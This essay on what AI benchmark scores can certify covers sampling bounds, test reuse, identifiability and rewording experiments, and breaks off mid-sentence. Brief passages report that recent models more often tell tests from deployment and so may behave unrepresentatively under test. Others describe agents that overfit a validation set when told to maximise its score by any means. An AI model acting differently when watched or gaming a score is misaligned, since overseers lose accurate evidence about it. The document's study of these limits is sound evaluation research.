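# Generalisation guarantees for AI systems: what benchmark scores can and cannot certify about unseen inputs

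## What a benchmark score says, and what a guarantee would say

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The items may be mathematics problems, science questions, language puzzles or programming tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. The practice took hold in the late 1980s. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It set concrete problems, released data for building solutions, and scored the entries on data that the entrants had not seen. Chief executives now also cite benchmark scores to shareholders, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that policymakers use them to gauge what current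 models can do.

Most of these readers care about questions that are not on the test. Generalisation is how well a model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. A generalisation guarantee is a justified statement about its performance on untested inputs.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Someone who reads "90%" might conclude any of the following:

- It got these 900 questions right.
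- It would get about 90% of similar questions right.
- It would get the same questions right if someone reworded them.
- It will be right 90% of the time at work.
- It will be right on my next question.

The claims require more evidence from the top of the list to the bottom, and each needs some evidence that the one above it does not. A claim does not necessarily imply the ones above it, since a model may work well in an office where nobody asks anything resembling the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly arrange the inferences that scientists draw from scores, with more conditions to satisfy at each step away from the data.

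### From the test to the next question

Even the count of correct outputs depends on a judge, the program, model or person that decides whether each output is correct. With multiple-choice questions, the judge compares a letter with an answer key, and the main worry is errors in the key. Longer work is harder to mark. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a model that writes a script, where the judge may check that the script runs but not what state it leaves the computer system in. The score is then no evidence about that state. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the same problem for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. It argues that a score of 82% does not establish that an agent has 82% of the intended capability when nobody has assessed how well the judge's verdicts track that capability.

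Going beyond the count requires a definition of "similar questions". Statisticians define them with an input distribution, which specifies the inputs a system may receive and how often each occurs. The error rate, or risk, is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance across the wider population of questions like them. The two can differ, and their uncertainty is calculated differently.

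Freiesleben and Zezulka write the distinction as two formulas. A model $f$, tested on $n$ questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, has the observed error

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where, for a test of this sort, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Here that comes to 100/1,000, or 10%. The error rate is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

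the average over all the question-and-answer pairs $(X, Y)$ that the distribution could produce, weighted by how often it produces them. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly. The observed error is a sound estimate of it if the test questions are independent of the model, if they are an i.i.d. sample, and if there are enough of them.

Evaluators test a model on a held-out sample, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing the model, so that the test is independent of the model. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a textbook page, explains that this independence is lost if the test data leak into the training. A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likens a contaminated test to an exam whose questions the student has already received.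 Evaluators have trouble ruling out contamination in language models because developers train them on enormous collections of web text whose contents the evaluators do not know. One remedy is to keep the questions secret, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that evaluates models on such blind data.

"I.i.d." stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that each question is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. A thousand questions about a hundred passages, ten to a passage, fail this condition, because a model that misreads one passage may lose ten points at once. A more basic problem is that people write or collect chemistry questions, and editors throw out the ambiguous ones, so the questions are not a random sample of all chemistry questions. "Similar questions" then means, at best,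 questions that the same sources and filters would have produced, which is a narrower population than most readers have in mind. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the i.i.d. assumption cannot be tested directly. Anyone relying on it has to argue for it from how the benchmark's makers collected the data.

A meaning-preserving variant of a question changes the wording but keeps the meaning and the correct answer. Suppose someone writes one for each of the 1,000 questions and the model again scores 900. The 100 wrong answers may all fall on questions that the model got right before, in which case it has kept only 800 of its original 900 correct answers. A stable average therefore does not show that the model would get the same questions right, because that claim is about each question separately.

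The mix of questions also changes when a system is put to work. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, and distribution shift is any difference between that and the distribution tested. If a model correctly answers 98% of routine questions and 58% of difficult ones, it scores 90% on a test with 80% routine and 20% difficult questions. In an office where 60% of the questions are difficult and the rest are routine, the same model is right 74% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

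Anyone who knew the office's mix could correct for this shift with simple arithmetic. Other differences are harder to correct for. The office may want a usable draft or a sensible follow-up question, and scoring against an answer key measures neither. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that a score can support a claim about a whole task only if there are reasons to think that the test problem captures the task, that the data represent the cases that arise in it, and that the metric reflects success at it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent models more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so their behaviour under test may also be unrepresentative.

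Average accuracy gives no guarantee for any fixed input, as Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. This would be true even if someone knew the exact average for exactly the right distribution, so a user who wants to be sure of a particular answer needs evidence about that answer. In the invented office, a user whose question happens to be difficult faces a 42% chance of a wrong answer, and may not be able to tell that the question is difficult.

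### What a guarantee can cover

A certificate is a bound on the error rate, or on the behaviour for particular inputs, that holds by proof or with a stated confidence, provided its assumptions are true. An example is "On questions from this source, the model errs at most 14% of the time, with 95% confidence." The confidence level applies to the procedure that produced the bound. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh samples and calculated a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. The 95% is easily misread as the chance that a given answer is correct.

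A certificate can also be true but useless. For example, "the model errs at most 100% of the time" is true of every model. Theorists call such statements vacuous bounds, and much of the work in some branches of the field goes into avoiding them.

Some guarantees hold on average over a distribution. They limit how often a model fails, but not which inputs it fails on. A model guaranteed to have an error rate of at most 1% could still fail on every question of a type that makes up 1% of the total.

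Other guarantees hold for every member of a defined set of inputs, such as every sentence that can be made by replacing words in a given question with listed synonyms. A single counterexample refutes such a guarantee. If the set is infinite, no number of successful tests can establish the guarantee, but a proof sometimes can. For example, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) proves properties of small trained blocks at every input size, where measurements had reached sizes of about a thousand. The proofs take the blocks' inputs as given, though, so measurement is still needed to determine how accurately the surrounding language model supplies them.

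A guarantee can also apply to a single output. Amit and colleagues, for example, train models to prove to a separate checking procedure that an answer is correct. A user who sees the proof pass has a reason to trust that answer, regardless of how well the model does on other questions.

None of these substitutes for the others. An average over a distribution does not guarantee the result on any single input. A proof about every member of a set covers only that set, which may be far smaller than the range of things people type. A checked proof of one answer does not show how often the model will produce another proven answer.

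Proofs of behaviour also require a specification that states precisely which inputs are covered and what counts as a correct or safe output. A specification for sorting a list of numbers needs only two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. It is hard to see how to write one for good legal advice. This explains why the strongest guarantees tend to be for the narrowest tasks.

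### Which inputs, which failures, with what confidence

A guarantee that leaves out any of these cannot be checked or relied on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, similarly says that anyone who reports a score difference as a difference in capability must state the intended interpretation, the population, how the test was run and what decision it is meant to inform.

The model's score of 900 right answers applies to the 1,000 questions as they were worded, under the instructions and settings the evaluators chose. It applies to a wider population of inputs only if there is reason to treat the questions as a sample from that population.

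A benchmark score reflects only the failures that the judge counts, and all of them count equally. A wrong date and a wrong drug dose each lose one point, while a correct multiple-choice answer reached through false reasoning loses none. If the judge only compares answers with a key, the score does not measure whether the model leaked private data or gave dangerous instructions along the way.

How confident we can be depends on the claim. The count of correct answers is in little doubt, apart from marking mistakes, although a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions and a second run might yield 893 or 906. A bare "90%" comes with no confidence level for other questions from the same source. Someone has to calculate one, and the calculation relies on the sampling conditions above. The score alone gives no basis for calculating a confidence level for claims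 about rewordings, the office or the next question.

Whether a score is enough also depends on the decision someone wants to make with it. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) lets $E$ be the map from each candidate system to the evidence that a benchmark yields about it, and $D$ the map from each system to the right action, such as "deploy" or "do not deploy". The benchmark settles the decision only if $D = \phi \circ E$ for some rule $\phi$, which means that the right action must be the same for any two systems with the same evidence. Suppose two medical assistants both score 900, but one fails on 100 questions about the history of medicine and the other on 100 questions about dosage. If the score is the only evidence, no rule can approve the first and reject the second. Publishing the results by topic would distinguish them, but raising the pass mark would not.

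### Certificates and rankings

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts against benchmarks. Critics object that people read scores as certificates. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) take the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. They argue that a benchmark claiming to measure general ability makes a similarly impossible claim, because any actual test is specific, finite and tied to a context. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that once careers and model releases depend on leaderboards, developers have a reason to optimise for the test, and it becomes harder to tell test preparation from real improvement.

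Defenders of benchmarks reply that they were built to rank models and do that well. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He grants all the standard objections, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, but argues that model rankings, unlike absolute scores, have carried over well from one dataset to another, at least in image recognition. He is less sure about language models. Since they train on unknown amounts of test-like material, a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

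Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that the two sides are mostly describing different uses of the same number. If a rival model gets 850 of the same 1,000 questions right, a developer choosing which of the two to build on can use the scores as a compass. The developer needs the ranking to be correct but can accept that both scores are inflated. A hospital deciding whether to let the first model answer patients needs a certificate, meaning a score that justifies trust in how well the model will answer that hospital's patients. A developer misled by a ranking loses some training time, whereas a bad decision to deploy usually harms people who had no say in the measurement.

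This seems right within its scope, and accepting it means accepting most of what the critics ask for. A reader who takes a 90% score as a guarantee about performance in the office or on the next question is treating it as a certificate, and a benchmark's good record at ranking models does not make it one. Koyejo observes that certificates exist in narrow, regulated fields such as aviation and medical devices, but writes that a general, reusable one is still missing for open-ended AI systems in real use.

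## Sampling theory: what a test score can prove

Given a score of 900 out of 1,000, a statistician can calculate how low the model's true accuracy could plausibly be. The calculation assumes nothing about the model, so it works equally well for a neural network or a person. It does assume that the questions are an i.i.d. sample of the inputs that matter, so its validity depends on how the test's makers chose them.

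### Two bounds on 900 out of 1,000

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the simpler bound in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy on some population of questions, and let $\hat p$ be its score on $n$ questions drawn independently from that population. For any margin $t > 0$,

$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

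The left side is the chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by $t$ or more. For 95% confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.996}{2000}} \approx 0.039.$$

So, with 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at least 86.1%. The example certificate in the previous section expresses this bound as an error rate of at most 14%.

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a tighter one in 1934, using the exact binomial distribution. Their method rules out every true accuracy that would make a score of 900 or more too unlikely. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would score 900 or more on about 2.7% of such tests. That is below 5%, so the method rules out 88%. A model with a true accuracy of 89% would do so about 17% of the time, so 89% remains possible. The dividing line is the value $p_L$ that solves

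$$\sum_{k=900}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{1000-k} = 0.05,$$

which is about 88.3%.

Hoeffding's bound is looser because, even when the score is 90%, it allows for as much variation as if the model were right half the time, which is when right-or-wrong marks vary most. But it covers more kinds of test than the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs right-or-wrong marks. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states the bound for any independent quantities with known limits, so it also works for essays marked between 0 and 1.

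Halving Hoeffding's margin requires four times as many questions. A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 questions, slightly more than the 14,042 in MMLU, a widely cited multiple-choice benchmark.

### Failures too rare to see

Average accuracy is often not the main worry. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an agent will delete a user's files by mistake, and sees it happen in none of 1,000 trials. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that 1,000 clean trials leave open, at 95% confidence, is

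$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

At that rate a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The shortcut $3/n$, known as the rule of three, can also be used to find how many trials a target rate requires. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the plan allows one failure. With Hoeffding's bound, the developer would need about 1.5 trillion, because the bound's margin does not shrink when failures are rare.

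In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a trial. If $R$ is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure and $C$ is the confidence level, the number of failure-free miles required is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

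That is the favourable case, in which nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20% of its value, Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Rates of more common events are much easier to bound, and a few million miles would be enough for injuries and crashes. Measuring the safety of a safer vehicle therefore takes more driving, because the events being counted are rarer.

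A developer can run a language model through a million prompts far faster than a car can drive a million miles, so some of these numbers are easier to reach for software. But a person or program has to judge every output. If the judge misses half of the failures, 3 million trials with no detected failure only show that the failure rate is below two in a million. If the judge wrongly flags one output in a thousand, people have about 3,000 false alarms to investigate. The bound also applies only to the tested system, so a developer who updates the model strictly speaking has to start counting again or give a reason why the old trials still apply.

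### Fifty variants of the same question

Both bounds assume that questions are sampled independently. Variants of one template, such as a word problem with the names and numbers changed, violate this assumption, as do questions about a shared passage. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 variants each, for a total of 5,000 items.

The correlation $\rho$ between marks on two variants of the same template measures the strength of the link. It is 0 if knowing one mark gives no help in predicting the other, and 1 if the two are always the same. With $m$ variants per template and $n$ items altogether, the variance of the score is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent items. Dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.5,

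$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{5000}{1 + 49\times 0.5} \approx 196.$$

For a model scoring 90%, the usual two-sided 95% margin of error grows from about 0.8 points to about 4.2 once the calculation accounts for correlation between variants of the same template. Writing more variants of the same 100 templates would hardly help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 200. Spreading the 5,000 items over 200 templates would help more, raising the effective sample size to about 385.

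The figure of 196 applies to claims about new templates. Someone who only cares about further variants of these 100 can treat the templates as fixed, and the 5,000 items then give a much smaller margin of error. So the margin of error depends on the population the claim is about.

Evaluators rarely know the correlation in advance, but they can resample the data in whole groups and see how much the score varies. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,728 responses from two models to only 24 underlying problems. They therefore calculated their confidence intervals by drawing 24 problems at random with replacement, 10,000 times, keeping all the responses to each problem together.

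### When developers reuse the test

The bounds also require that nobody used the test to choose the model. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the danger with a cartoon. If scientists test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The same thing happens with models. If 1,000 models each had a true accuracy of 87% and made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would score about 90% on a test of 1,000 questions. A developer who picked that model and applied the Clopper–Pearson bound would conclude that its accuracy was above 88%, when it was actually 87%.

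There is a cheap correction if the developer fixes the list of models before seeing any scores. The chance that at least one of $k$ bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing. This rule, the union bound, changes Hoeffding's margin to

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 questions, the margin is 3.9 points for one model and 7.0 points for 1,000 models, so a thousandfold increase in the number of models less than doubles the margin.

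In practice, developers look at one score before deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), describe data analysts in general as working this way, proposing new hypotheses after seeing earlier results. Reusing test data like this can make scores much less reliable than choosing from a fixed list does.

A participant who knows nothing about the subject can score about 79% on a yes/no test of 1,000 questions, even if the host reveals only total scores. The participant first submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random. About half score slightly above 500 by luck, and most of the others score slightly below. The participant then reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets, so that nearly every sheet matches the answer key on slightly more than half the questions. A majority vote across the sheets on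 each question combines these small advantages and produces the 79% score, but the participant would still be right only half the time on new questions. For 1,001 sheets fixed in advance, the union bound would have allowed an excess of only 7 points, but it does not cover this last sheet, which was built using the scores of the others.

The Ladder mechanism (2015) limits what participants can learn. The host computes each score privately and compares it with the best so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the host publishes it, rounded. Otherwise the host repeats the last published score. Participants would then learn almost nothing from most of the random sheets in the example.

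This protection requires more test questions. When a test of $n$ questions is used only once, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The best earlier error bound for a leaderboard shrank as $1/n^{1/3}$, so halving it took eight times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this to $1/n^{0.4}$ with a randomised version of the Ladder, which reduces the multiple to between five and six. Participants can also cheat by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant holds $M$ accounts, the Ladder needs roughly $M/\epsilon^3$ samples to keep its error within $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

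Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analyse a stricter version in which the host returns one bit per submission: either it beat the best so far or it did not. Everything the developer learns from the test is then a list of which submissions succeeded, and it is possible to count the lists. Suppose the developer may make 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in

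$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

ways. Each list leads to one particular model, once the training data and any random choices are fixed. A union bound over all 14 million possible models therefore covers whichever one the developer ends up with. On 5,000 test questions the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. If the host returned exact scores for all 50 submissions, the same counting would give a margin of about 20 points for the last.

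The argument fails if test items reach the model by another route. Bertran and colleagues point out that the one-bit rule does not limit what a language model memorised from the test during pre-training. The theory also helps little with the many benchmarks that anyone can download. Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that statisticians wanted test sets kept in a vault and that machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Once a test is public, nobody can count what developers have learned from it. Overfitting has often been much milder than this worst case, as Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found in over a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, but that finding describes past practice and does not make the bound hold.

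### Questions that nobody drew at random

Benchmark questions, as the chemistry example showed, are rarely a random sample of the population that readers have in mind. Some test makers choose untypical questions on purpose. For ANLI, a benchmark that tests whether one statement follows from another, people wrote examples in repeated rounds against a model to make the set hard. A model's accuracy on ANLI could therefore be well below its accuracy on ordinary sentences. A benchmark of tidy exam questions could instead overstate how well a model handles less tidy ones.

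An average score gives every question the same weight. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that equal weighting is right only if the questions represent the intended use, and that uses differ. They examined ANLI and three other benchmarks with models that are now several generations old. To see whether questions were related, they shuffled each model's marks among the questions, which preserved its average. Models tended to succeed and fail on the same groups of questions more in the real data than in the shuffled data. On ANLI, the link was often a shared cause of failure, such as weak arithmetic, rather than similar wording.

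If the evaluator draws every question separately from the target population, a bound holds even when several questions test the same weakness. The overlap matters here because the benchmark's makers decide, perhaps without realising it, how many questions test that weakness. When Ailem and colleagues weighted the questions differently, some models moved by up to five places in the ranking. Under 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's accuracy on three of the benchmarks changed by up to 10%, though random weights on about a thousand questions would produce much of that spread even if the questions were a perfect random sample. The ranking changes are also partly noise, since one of the weighting schemes used only a few representative questions. Still, neither Hoeffding's bound nor Clopper and Pearson's accounts for the wrong choice of weights.

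A million hand-picked questions would make the bound very narrow, but it would still apply to the same population. Statisticians can sometimes extend a bound to a different distribution if they know something about how it differs from the original.

### What correct answers leave open

Without any assumptions, correct answers to some questions do not constrain the answers to others. Suppose a model has answered every test question correctly, and 20 yes/no questions remain untested. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to answer those 20, and each is compatible with a perfect score on the test. On any one untested question, exactly half of them are wrong, however long the test was.

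Sampling theory requires fixing the model before drawing the test questions at random. A model that is wrong on a large share of the population is then very unlikely to avoid the questions it gets wrong by luck. The random draw therefore supports a guarantee about average performance on untested questions from the same population, but it gives no information about inputs that could never have been drawn.

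Machine learning theorists describe this as a problem of identifiability. A property of a model is identifiable from a set of observations if no two candidate models can match on all the observations and differ in the property. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that language models fail this condition even with unlimited test data from the training distribution. Their standard of comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$,

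$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the model matches the true distribution, which is also when the usual test loss is lowest. A text that never occurs has $p(x)=0$ and contributes nothing to the sum, so how a model continues it has no effect on the test loss.

They demonstrated this with an artificial language. Every string in it is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it obeys two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model could still make the counts match by adding two b's. The researchers trained one small transformer in the ordinary way and two others with an additional objective, which rewarded matching the counts on such prompts in one case and discouraged it in the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but they behaved very differently from one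 another on these prompts. The ordinary model matched the counts on 43.7% of them, averaged over 20 training runs.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version of this for prompts that are very rare but have a nonzero probability. It concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In the mathematical setting they study, for any model with this ability there is another that lacks it on sufficiently long prompts, and whose divergence from the first is as small as one likes. This is possible because any particular long prompt is so rare that changing the answer to it hardly affects the average.

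Two networks can compute the same function with different internal parameters, and may then respond differently to further training. Even testing the original models on every possible input could not show which would adapt better.

### Seven policies with the same score

Luo and colleagues turn identifiability into a check that evaluators can make before they run a model. The evaluator lists some ways a system might behave, states the property to be measured and works out what each behaviour would produce under the planned test. If two behaviours differ in the property but produce the same observations, the test cannot measure that property. More questions of the same kind will not help, since any rule for interpreting the results must give both behaviours the same verdict. The previous section described a similar condition for deployment decisions, where systems with the same evidence had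 to call for the same action.

They tried this on small logic problems made of facts and if-then rules, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. A solver program determined the right answer. For example, "Anne is kind" and "kind people are patient" imply that Anne is patient. If an edit replaces the fact about Anne's kindness with an irrelevant one, the answer becomes "unknown". If an edit only adds that Bob is tall, the answer stays the same. They wanted to measure whether a system changes its answer only when the right answer changes, regardless of how the answers are labelled or read from the system.

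Luo and colleagues wrote seven answering policies, and only one has this property. Of the other six, one always keeps its original answer and another changes its answer after any edit. Some depend on which of the letters A, B and C labels each answer. The rest work only when the model writes out its choice, or only when the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to each option. The table shows what happens as the test includes more kinds of observation.

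| What the test observes | Observations per problem | Groups of policies it can tell apart | Faulty policies that look ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Also an edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Also an edit that leaves the answer unchanged | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Also the second way of reading answers | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Also all six ways of assigning the letters | 36 | 7 | 0 |

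An ordinary accuracy test corresponds to the top row, where all seven policies look the same. But an evaluator can pick out the ideal policy with just two of the 36 observations if they are well chosen, such as a written answer after an edit that matters and a probability comparison after an edit that does not, with suitable letter assignments. There are 26 such pairs. So few observations are enough because the list of policies is short, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might require more.

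The audit involves no AI model, so a separate test checked whether the distinction matters for real ones. It used two small models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On a balanced set of 48 problems, the models got 62.0% of the original versions right, but they got the original and both edits right only 32.4% of the time. Some of that gap may be a reaction to the form of the edits, because the two kinds differ in wording and length. The results do not show how current large models would do, or how either tested model would handle ordinary language. In this test, however, accuracy on the original problems was a poor substitute for the property of interest.

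### Real models are not arbitrary functions

Training produces some of the functions consistent with the test much more readily than others, a tendency known as inductive bias, so a deployed function is not a random pick from them. The artificial language gives direct evidence of this bias. Test loss did not depend on whether the ordinary transformer matched the counts on impossible prompts, yet the trained model matched them 43.7% of the time, while an untrained model never did.

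Experiments by Bertran and colleagues may help explain why heavily reused tests have stayed informative. They had an AI agent develop models on eight datasets, using repeated feedback from a validation set, which is a sample held back for comparing candidates. A second agent summarised the resulting method in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, came within 5% of the first agent's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. If a good method fits into so few words, it cannot contain much information about the quirks of the validation set.

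But the pattern depends on how developers behave. When the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on fresh data. A summary of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the performance of any of these 38 checkpoints, or of 6 of the other 64. The fresh data came from the same distribution as the validation set, so none of these results are evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

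To support a guarantee about such inputs, the reply's defenders have to show that training favours functions that are correct on them. Showing that it favours simple functions is not enough, because a wrong function can be simple too. Of the seven policies, the one that always keeps its original answer is arguably simpler than the ideal one, and it is close to what the two small models often did. In the first trial by Luo and colleagues, the models solved the original problem and handled both edits correctly in 32 of 576 cases. In 164, they solved the original but kept their answer after an edit had made it wrong.

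The defenders also need to say how strong the bias is. A rate of 43.7% is good evidence that something other than test loss shapes the model's behaviour, but nobody would rely on a system that followed a rule less than half the time. Theorists have used simplicity to derive bounds on the error rate, but the standard bounds again assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

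## Controlled experiments: the same question asked differently

Sampling theory does not cover questions that the test could never have contained, but experimenters can test a model on some of them. Usually they change something about a benchmark question and compare the model's answers to the two versions. Since each question is compared only with its own altered version, it does not matter that some questions are harder than others.

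Experiments differ in what they hold fixed. For example, the original problem might be "Sam buys 4 pens at $3 each. How much does Sam pay?" The paraphrase "What do 4 pens cost Sam at $3 apiece?" keeps the meaning, so the answer is still $12. Changing the problem to 7 pens at $6 keeps only the method of solution, and the answer becomes $42. Other experiments alter the layout, add spelling mistakes or insert an irrelevant sentence. A model that fails after a paraphrase probably depends on the wording, but failure after a change of numbers may only mean that the new multiplication was harder.

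### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

The best-known experiment of this kind changed the names and numbers in mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times. They tested 25 models, now several generations old, on the resulting 5,000 problems. Accuracy fell on the new problems, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. When they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%.

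A decline across 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would appear to get worse.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, all open (free to download) and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They analysed each one's answers with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives every template its own level of difficulty, shared by the original problem and its 50 variants. It then estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change, on any template, when the problem is a variant rather than the original. They measured the uncertainty of this estimate by resampling whole templates 2,000 times, as Luo and colleagues did with whole problems.

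Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and this count is not corrected for the chance of false positives across 20 tests.

The other 12 models may still have declined. Each model answered the 100 originals once, so a three-point gap may reflect only three questions, and a test of this size can easily miss a small decline. The re-evaluation is good evidence against a large decline in every model, but weak evidence that any particular model was unaffected.

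Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. The share of numbers below a given size differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues scored each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem containing 5, 20 and 300 scores about 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5, so each extra digit adds roughly one. When they included this score in the analysis, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

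Długosz and colleagues then varied the worked examples that precede each question in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the decline was no longer significant under any of the four alternative formats. For the small model phi-2, it remained significant when the examples were in ordinary language but not when they asked for a short program, which a computer then ran. This suggests that phi-2 could set up the calculation but not carry it out. For all but two models, the researchers found a better explanation for the decline than patterns learned from the training data.

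In their view, arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. This is a fair reply to Mirzadeh and colleagues, who made a claim about reasoning. But the distinction does not matter to a user who needs the right total, and a guarantee about "the same problem with other numbers" would have to state how large the numbers may get.

### Twenty wordings of one problem

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) changed how problems were posed but kept the correct answer fixed. Their tool, BenchDrift, developed at IBM, uses one language model to write variants of a problem, a second to discard any whose answer has changed, and a third to mark the tested model's replies. Many variants go well beyond paraphrase. Some retell the problem for a farmer or an artist, and others split it into a series of smaller questions.

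They tested eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. Each problem had about 20 variants on average. The table gives the GSM8K results. The last column, calculated from the first two columns of scores, shows, of the problems a model solved in the original wording, how many it failed in at least one other wording.

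| Model | Original wording | Every wording right | At least one right | Solved problems that some variant broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 94% |
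| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 88.8% | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 1.4% | 88.6% | 97% |

It is tempting to read Phi-4's row as showing that its real accuracy is 38.2% and that the other 55 points came from lucky wording. But getting every variant right is a much harder test than getting one right. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each variant, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all 20 right is

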